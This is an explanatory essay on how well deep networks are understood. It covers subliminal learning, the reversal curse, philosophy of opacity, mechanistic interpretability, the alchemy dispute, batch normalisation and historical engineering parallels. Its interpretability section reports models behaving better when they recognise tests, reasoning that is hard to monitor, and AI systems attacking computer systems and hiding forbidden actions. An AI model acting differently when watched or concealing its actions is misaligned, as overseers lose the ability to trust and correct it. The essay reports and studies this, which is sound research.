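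The theorem covers only a single training step near the common starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses. Kitkana and Arora tested a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their networks had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

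The student's updates were almost unrelated to those that would have taught it digits directly (the average cosine was only 0.0075), but the two agreed slightly on most steps. When the researchers removed the agreeing part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. Many small changes in a consistent direction had added up, as they do in an adversarial example. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to explain why more extra outputs transmit more of the skill, and why random noise works better than real images.

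*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a language model, the teacher, to love cats works mainly by adding one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student model trained on those numbers learns to add a similar direction because doing so helps it reproduce them, and that direction makes it favour cats. Removing the direction from the teacher eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

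The same direction would affect numbers differently in a different model, which would explain why transfer between models usually fails. Across 16 animals, the better a steering vector worked when added directly to the original model, the more of the preference a student picked up, as the account predicts. Students did not learn preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports the account with measurements of 30 students, which had moved an average of 26% of the way along their teachers' directions.

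### How fragile is subliminal learning?

Most of these experiments with public models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

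Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training. It occurred with the adaptive methods that developers normally use, but not with plain gradient descent. These results do not contradict the theorem, which rules out a step away from the teacher but does not guarantee that the step goes far enough to matter. The digit experiment trained all of a network's weights, so the basic effect is not an artefact of low-rank training. But it is unclear how much risk the effect poses when a company trains all the weights of a large language model.

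Researchers also disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, which suggests that their order matters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with a random draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. Those models had only 160 million parameters, so larger ones may differ. The teacher and student may not always need a common start, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary prose, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models of different designs.

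### Facts learned in one direction

Models can also generalise less than people expect, as in the reversal curse. A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can usually say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. They had not predicted this; two of them came across it while working on another paper.

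*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the main experiment. The researchers invented celebrities, so the model could not already know about them, and fine-tuned it on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in only one order. When they gave the model a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

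The way language models learn partly explains this in hindsight. Training on that sentence raises the probability of the film's title after the director's name, but the loss doesn't reward the model for predicting the name after the title. These are different prediction tasks, even though the two statements are logically equivalent.

Results from models with other training objectives support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. Both models learned facts in which a description came before a name, then had to give the description when shown the name. GLM answered about 80% correctly and Llama none. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

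In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which most facts are rare, so many of them may appear in only one order. Training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

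Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, for example in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. But the scores above come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how often current models fail. A model that can search the web may answer a reversed question correctly without having stored the fact in that direction, so a fair test would have to use invented facts and no search.

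## What does it mean to understand a neural network, and how much is understood?

The explanations described so far are of different kinds. The proof that gradient descent finds the smallest solution in linear regression explains a result of training for all such models, without describing any of them in detail. We also know the trigonometric method that the grokking network uses after training, but this does not explain why training produced that method. So when people say that nobody understands deep networks, it helps to ask which kind of explanation they think is missing.

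People who say that neural networks are not understood may mean that we lack a theory of training, which would explain why training produces a network that works. They may instead mean that we can't explain how a particular trained network produces its outputs. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on this second problem, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Scientists may also complain that they have learned nothing about the world from a model. For example, a network could predict schizophrenia from medical records better than doctors can without helping them understand why people develop it.

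Progress on one of these may not bring progress on the others. A good theory of training might explain why networks that recognise skin cancer do well on new photographs, but not which marks on the skin a particular network responds to. A doctor who knew which marks those were might still not know why they are associated with cancer.

### How opaque is a deep network?

Philosophers discuss this as epistemic opacity, a term they take from Paul Humphreys. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan gives Humphreys's definition as the extent to which a model's process and the output derived from it are inaccessible to scientists and modellers. On this definition, opacity is a matter of degree and depends on what people can grasp, so a model can be opaque even if anyone can look up its weights.

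Sullivan points out that much opacity is harmless. A program can compute 7! by keeping a running product or by expanding it to 7 × 6 × 5 × ⋯ × 1 before multiplying, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not have to know which method the computer uses. But if the scientist knows only the model's inputs and outputs, it is hard to see how the model could explain anything. Deep networks lie between these two cases, because their builders know how they trained the network and how to check it on new data, but not why training settled on these weights.

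### Can a model that nobody understands explain the world?

Sullivan argues that a model with this moderate level of opacity can still give us understanding of the world. The obstacle, in her view, is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

Sullivan's simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, representing people who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own kind. A counter with fewer than that moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no counter moves, and the board ends up segregated. We can learn from the model without following the individual moves, and it makes no difference whether it runs on a computer or on a checkerboard with coins. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, but not that any real city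 became segregated that way. Limited evidence for that came only years later, when W. A. V. Clark tested the model against people's actual preferences in studies published in 1991 and 1992.

Sullivan then compares several deep networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already judge moles by their appearance and know a good deal about why appearance matters, so the link is strong, and Sullivan thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its training photographs showed mainly white skin, so this holds only for some patients.)

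The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical conditions. Joel Dudley, one of its builders, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network predicted illness more accurately than earlier methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its builders guessed that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so being tested is only weak evidence of having it. If so, the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a poor guide to what causes disease.

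One network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it told a gay person from a straight one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both orientation and the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the theory.

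This comparison supports Sullivan's main point, because the networks differ in how much they can explain even though people understand their workings about equally badly. But I doubt that the two problems are as separate as the argument requires. The face network is poor evidence for the hormone theory partly because researchers found out what it responds to. Sullivan mentions a similar case, a classifier that told dogs from wolves by the snow in the background, and recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. These maps make a network a little less opaque, so some of the evidence for the link has to come from looking at how the network works.

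Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. They find it tenable but not very interesting on a weak notion, and think it fails on a strong one, in particular for explanatory understanding (knowing why something is the case). For example, a doctor can learn from the melanoma network that a mole is probably cancerous, but the doctor's knowledge of why cancerous moles look as they do comes from medicine. If the network used a warning sign new to medicine, the doctor could not name the sign, let alone explain it, without finding out what the network responds to.

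### What an explanation would require

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) sets out conditions for explanatory understanding that are meant to suit most existing theories of it. The main example is weather forecasting. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The inputs were the same quantities at two earlier times, plus some information on terrain and sunlight. Together, 32 of these networks forecast the weather only slightly worse than a leading European model, although they were built with almost no knowledge of meteorology. Later networks have outperformed the traditional models.

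Suppose such a network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. The left column lists Beisbart's conditions for saying that forecasters now understand why the storm occurred, and the right column applies them to this case.

| Condition | The thunderstorm |
|---|---|
| There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, contains something like a law or a cause, and leaves out what is irrelevant | The network may contain one, but nobody knows |
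| The explanation is correct, or at least fits the central data | The forecast fits the data, but a right answer can have wrong reasons |
| The forecasters accept the explanation | They can accept the forecast, but not an explanation they cannot identify |
| They can use it, for example to work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions | They can run the network again, but cannot work out the answer themselves |
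| They have good grounds for accepting it | Past accuracy is a reason to trust the forecasts, not any particular explanation |

Most of the failures follow from the first. According to Beisbart, the network has to contain an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does, so they can neither commit themselves to that explanation nor use it. By contrast, researchers know the grokking network's rule and can apply it to new sums on paper, but that network is far simpler.

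Beisbart still thinks networks can help explain things. Forecasters could change the sunlight in the input, see how the forecast responds, and then investigate whether the real atmosphere depends on sunlight in the same way. The explanation would come from that investigation, for which the network supplies a clue. Sullivan says something very similar about Deep Patient, whose correlations doctors could test in clinical trials. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of these activities should be called understanding.

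Researchers can make quite a lot of progress without knowing what a network responds to if its inputs have names. For example, if a network's predictions change with a particular blood test, doctors can study that test. Progress is much harder with photographs, because the network may use a pattern of thousands of pixels that nobody can describe.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the features behind adversarial examples may be real patterns that people cannot see, in which case a network that relies on them is not simply making a mistake. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns do carry information about the labels.

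It is less clear whether these patterns carry information about cats. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the network might have picked up traces of how people took, chose or shrank the pictures. Sullivan's demand for a link therefore applies here. Photographs from an entirely different source would be a better test, and if the patterns also held in those, there would be good reason to call them real. Scientists accept findings about ultraviolet light, which they cannot see either, but they know how the instruments that detect it work. They would need a similar account of how the trained model works.

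### Taking a trained model apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide such accounts. The review *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* describes the standard procedure as splitting a model into interacting components, explaining what each one computes, and checking that the components have the claimed effects.

Researchers begin by looking for features. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

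h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ⋯

Each d is a direction and each f is a number, zero or greater, for how active that feature is. Training chooses the directions so as to minimise

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second penalizes active features, so most stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most and names the feature. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract many nameable features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

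The next step is to work out how features affect one another, which researchers call tracing a circuit. A model that judges whether a film review is favourable might have one feature for praise and another for sarcasm. If the praise feature has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of +1.5 to the output, it contributes +3. If the sarcasm feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of −4, it contributes −4. The total is −1, so the model classifies the review as unfavourable. Tracing a real circuit means following such contributions backwards from the output through many layers. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that does this for a single prompt and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

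The account is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the model. In the film example, switching off the sarcasm feature should raise the total to +3 and reverse the verdict. If the model still classifies the review as unfavourable, the account is incomplete, perhaps because sarcasm also reaches the output by a second route. The steering experiments on emergent misalignment were interventions of this type, although they tested single features rather than whole circuits.

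### How much of a large model can people read?

For several years, most researchers in the field believed that studying individual units, or neurons, was a poor way to understand a network, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition.

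Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped produce some of the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was largely a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

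A 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata reports much higher figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. Many functions that seemed unrelated were connected by the neuron's history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

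If Cammarata is right, the superposition explanation of adversarial examples loses some of its support. The toy experiments would still support it, because researchers produced superposition deliberately in them. Chris Potts of Stanford, however, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

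The 96% and 0.01% figures can describe the same kind of system because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can name. Hilton is talking about how the model works, which a list of those jobs does not explain, just as a list of job titles does not explain a company's decisions. Even a small share of unexplained parts matters when many parts act together. If an output depends on 100 neuron poles, and people have an independent 97% chance of understanding each one, they have about a 5% chance of understanding all 100. Even if they did, they would still have to work out how the 100 interact.

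The count also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, as Cammarata acknowledges. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. This shows that a small number of neurons account for most of the model's performance on any given token. But a 2.9% rise is not negligible, since it equals the predicted gap in loss between Chinchilla and the clearly weaker Gopher.

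Researchers can also find meaning where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 regions has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond.

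Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. For an audit of neurons, the obvious control is to give the same auditor an untrained network. Goodfire partly addresses this worry by reporting that its automatic descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons become active, which is a better test than whether a description sounds right.

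Other researchers try to translate a model's whole internal state at once instead of naming its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activity values into a passage of text, and the other learns to rebuild the values from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the text has to contain information about the activity.

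This training does not directly reward text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code in which words lose their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text nevertheless became more informative during training. They used the method at Anthropic before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was taking a test, although its written output did not mention this. They confirmed such findings with independent methods. The translations are useful leads, but they describe the information present at one moment, not the mechanism that produced it.

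### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) announced in December that the team had spent the past year moving away from this goal and towards problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. He wrote that the team and others had made disappointing progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models act in complicated environments and reason at length before they answer.

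The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 improving their standard score, which measures how accurately a given number of active features can rebuild a layer's activity. But nobody knew what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and the team could not say how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few nameable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

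*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers measure their progress on a concrete task and try the simplest methods first. In its main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted from the model's activity a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team did this without having to explain the rest of the network. However, the correction was only partial, and the rate in an altered model may differ from the rate in ordinary use.

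Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making good progress in translating internal activity into text.

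Lindsey also describes a growing need to understand what happens inside models. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

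Neither team has called the larger aim worthless. Nanda's team writes that it cannot rule out success with more time and investment, and does not want all such work to stop. One commenter on its post defended the work more strongly, arguing that people who make the most important discoveries can rarely say beforehand how those discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have pointed to the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Both may be right, which is a reason for a field to support both kinds of work, even if a single company with urgent problems sensibly prefers one.

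Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more practical reason to want a fuller account. Developers can learn that a model is vulnerable to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safeguards, only by finding one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge it contains. Partial methods cannot make this possible. One well-chosen feature may explain why a model misbehaved on one occasion, but to show that the model has no hidden tendency to misbehave, researchers would have to know that they had not overlooked anything.

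Cammarata's results make that look less hopeless than it did in 2025, because researchers may be able to study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. Cammarata proposes having large numbers of AI agents run experiments on neurons and circuits to test explanations of them. It is still unknown whether explanations of single neurons can be combined into an account of a whole model, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

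## Has engineering run ahead of science before, and is machine learning a similar case?

Developers keep producing better models although nobody can fully explain the existing ones. They can do this because improving a design does not require understanding why it works. Anyone who can make many versions and measure how well each one performs can keep the best, vary it again, and repeat.

Machine learning suits this procedure unusually well. A new version may need only a few changed lines of code, and researchers can quickly check on a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring rule) whether the change helped. They can therefore improve their systems without explaining why the changes work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) calls careful testing of this kind "operational rigor". Aeronautical engineers use it to check that a machine behaves as theory requires,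 but Nguyen argues that in AI it takes the place of understanding.

Nguyen thinks that many other fields have no clear equivalent of this loop between scoring and improvement, but biochemistry has a close one. *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding* (Hammack and Anderson, 2022) describes how the chemical engineer Frances Arnold took an enzyme that breaks down milk protein and adapted it to work in a harsh solvent. An enzyme is a chain of roughly 500 amino acids of about 20 kinds, which allows some 10⁶⁵⁰ different chains, and nobody could calculate which would work. Arnold made copies with one or two amino acids changed, tested them, kept the best, and repeated the process with that one. Only 9,500 chains differ from a given chain of 500 in a single place, so each round was a manageable search. After ten rounds the enzyme worked almost as well in the solvent as the original did in water.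 Arnold won a Nobel Prize for this method in 2018 and said that researchers still "struggle to explain" how such enzymes work.

Training selects a network's weights by gradient descent, and researchers select again when they choose between network designs. This second selection may partly explain why training succeeds so often despite theoretical reasons to expect trouble. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht point out that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. The designs in use are therefore the ones that suit gradient descent, and training them with a faster optimiser can produce a worse test error.

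Selection can also go wrong. An engineer who tries many useless changes will probably find one that scores better by luck, and may keep and publish it. Selection improves only what the test measures. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, a weakness that a test set full of cows in pastures would not reveal.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Rahimi and Recht received an award for an earlier paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi, who worked at Google, said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi was worried because machine-learning systems were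 starting to affect health care and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

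LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, although the networks worked well in practice. They turned to methods with convex losses, for which they could prove theorems. He likened this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

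LeCun had worked on neural networks through those years, so he knew the history well, but he was also defending his own side. The demand for proofs was probably not the only reason researchers doubted neural networks. Nguyen says early neural networks had mixed results and attributes much of their later success to faster hardware and larger datasets. A researcher in the 1990s who had neither could have doubted neural networks without caring about proofs.

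Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their language suggested. Rahimi answered within hours, and in his *Response to Yann LeCun* he agreed that alchemical methods were important because they speed up progress and fix immediate problems. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would let researchers pass on what they had learned, rather than mathematics for its own sake, since newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run. They were not asking anyone to slow down, but they thought "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort.

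*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a commentary from the same week, therefore seems right to say that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi had not made. The two did still disagree about theorems. LeCun replied that there may be no simple ones specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a theorist, accepts LeCun's streetlight image as a warning to people who want to find their keys, but people who want to understand the terrain can sensibly begin where the light is and work outwards.

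Rahimi and several collaborators followed the speech with a paper, which they presented in April 2018. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, the paper documented examples of the problem and proposed remedies. For example, Rahimi recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes.

### A method that outlived its explanation

Batch normalisation was one of Rahimi's examples of a technique that works and that nobody understands. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster. For each unit in a layer, the network takes the unit's values over the current small batch of examples and rescales them to have mean 0 and variance 1:

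x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The parameters γ and β are learned during training and let the network restore the original scale if that helps.

Suppose a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If training then changes the earlier layers so that the values double to 4, 8, 12 and 16, the normalised values stay the same.

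Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the way each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it learn. With normalisation, a leading ImageNet classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. This did not show that their explanation was right, because faster training would be expected under any explanation of why normalisation helps.

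Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the instability. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each normalisation, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in an unnormalised network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the unnormalised network. The same amount of noise stopped an unnormalised network from training at all.

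They also measured the shift more directly, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it are updated:

shift = ‖G − G′‖

where G is the layer's gradient before the earlier layers change and G′ is its gradient afterwards. Batch normalisation often increased this shift. In a 25-layer linear network, the version without normalisation had almost none, yet the normalised version trained far better. The original explanation is hard to maintain after these results.

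Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation instead makes the loss landscape smoother, so that the gradient changes less from one point to the next and training can take larger steps. They proved a version of this for a single layer and measured the effect in whole networks. Other normalisation methods that did not stabilise layer inputs helped about as much. They concluded that the success of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous".

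Their own explanation soon met with difficulties. To see why, take a loss shaped like a parabola, ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with step size η gives

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t)

If λ is greater than 2/η, the bracket is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in real networks the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there. This happened with and without batch normalisation, so the normalised network did not follow a smoother path. The path had looked smoother in one of Santurkar's experiments because the team measured it over 30 times the length of the actual steps. The difference disappeared when it was measured over one step.

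The smoothing account may still explain why batch normalisation permits larger steps, but it does not explain why the normalised network in the 2021 experiments trained faster even when both networks used the same step size. Those experiments used a small part of CIFAR-10 and computed each gradient from all the training examples, so ordinary training with small batches could differ. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) explores another possibility, that normalisation helps because it separates the length of a layer's weights from their direction.

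Engineers adopted batch normalization without waiting for researchers to settle why it works. IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes the method as still standard in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. In July 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award for their paper, whose title includes the disputed explanation. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on their award talk, says the prize was deserved simply because the method is so well established and made very deep networks practical.

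Language models mostly use a related method, layer normalisation. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), batch normalisation does worse in these models because the statistics of the data differ between training and use. Leading language models are still trained with normalisation, although researchers have removed it from trained GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) surveys attempts to replace it with simpler functions.

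Batch normalisation thus supports the claim that practice can advance without a correct explanation. A theory, rather than blind trial, led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method, but it apparently works for some other reason. Lacking the correct explanation, researchers have had to find out by trial which kinds of normalisation suit which networks.

### Engines, aeroplanes and reactors

The steam engine fits LeCun's account well, and Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* treats it as perhaps the best example of practical work leading to fundamental laws. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712. In 1769 James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel because the steam condensed in a separate vessel and the main cylinder stayed hot. Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of heat engines until 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics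 into roughly its modern form in the early 1850s.

Watt did use science. He was an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, he measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine wasted, and he knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had studied how much heat it takes to turn water into steam. But Watt could not have said how good an engine could possibly get. In modern terms, Carnot's answer is that an engine can turn at most a fraction

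1 − T_cold / T_hot

of its heat into work, where the temperatures are those at which it takes in and gives off heat, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 21%. For steam at 200°C it is 38%. Nobody could have established a limit on all possible engines by testing the existing ones. The theory also gave engineers something to aim for, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine closer to Carnot's ideal. Carnot had reached his result while believing that heat is a fluid which engines do not use up, so here too a mistaken idea led to something of lasting value.

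Powered flight is a less tidy example, because the equations for the motion of air came before the aeroplane. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had worked them out by 1845, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But nobody could solve the equations for a wing, and a simpler theory that ignored friction had led Jean d'Alembert in 1752 to the absurd conclusion that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a small wind tunnel and compared up to 200 model wings. A usable theory of lift came between about 1902 and 1919, mainly from Martin Kutta, Nikolai Joukowski and Ludwig Prandtl. It let designers calculate much of a wing's lift and drag before building it.

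The Wrights flew without a theory of this kind, as LeCun says, but they had tested small parts under controlled conditions and knew which shapes worked better and by how much. Rahimi was asking for something close to that, so the example also supports his argument.

Some of LeCun's other examples depend on which science is meant. Radio came before information theory, as he writes, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone used them to send a message. LeCun also writes that the computer came before computer science, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

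In nuclear engineering, the science clearly came first. The blog post *Which came first, science or engineering?* gives the atomic bomb as its example, and the reactor is similar. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942. Whether a reactor runs depends on k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Over a thousand generations, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01 and shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size if k is 0.99.

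Someone who stacked uranium and graphite without this theory would have got no useful power from any pile below the threshold, and so would have had no reason to prefer one pile to another. Fermi's group learned a great deal from smaller piles, but only because they knew from the theory what to measure in piles that did not work. Trial and error needs partial successes to build on. Machine learning is more like flight than nuclear power in this respect, because a poor wing still produces some lift and a small network still classifies some images correctly.

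Lists such as LeCun's also include only inventions that a theory eventually explained. They show that a technology can go without a theory for a century, but they are weak evidence that one will always be found. Alchemists used trial and error for far longer than a century, and no theory ever explained how to make gold in a furnace.

### How far does the comparison hold?

People designed the parts of a steam engine and knew what they were for, as Watt did when he added a separate condenser. Thermodynamics therefore only had to explain heat engines in general. But training finds the method a neural network uses, and even a complete theory of training might not tell us what that method is. Arnold's enzymes are a better parallel than engines, because selection produced them, much as training produces a network's method, and Arnold cannot fully explain them.

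Researchers can observe and control a neural network more completely than an engine or an enzyme. Watt could not follow the heat through every part of a cylinder, but a researcher can record every number in a network, rerun it exactly, and change one weight at a time. As Nguyen notes, mathematics and code specify a network completely, so theorists do not have to worry that their equations describe a slightly different object from the real one.

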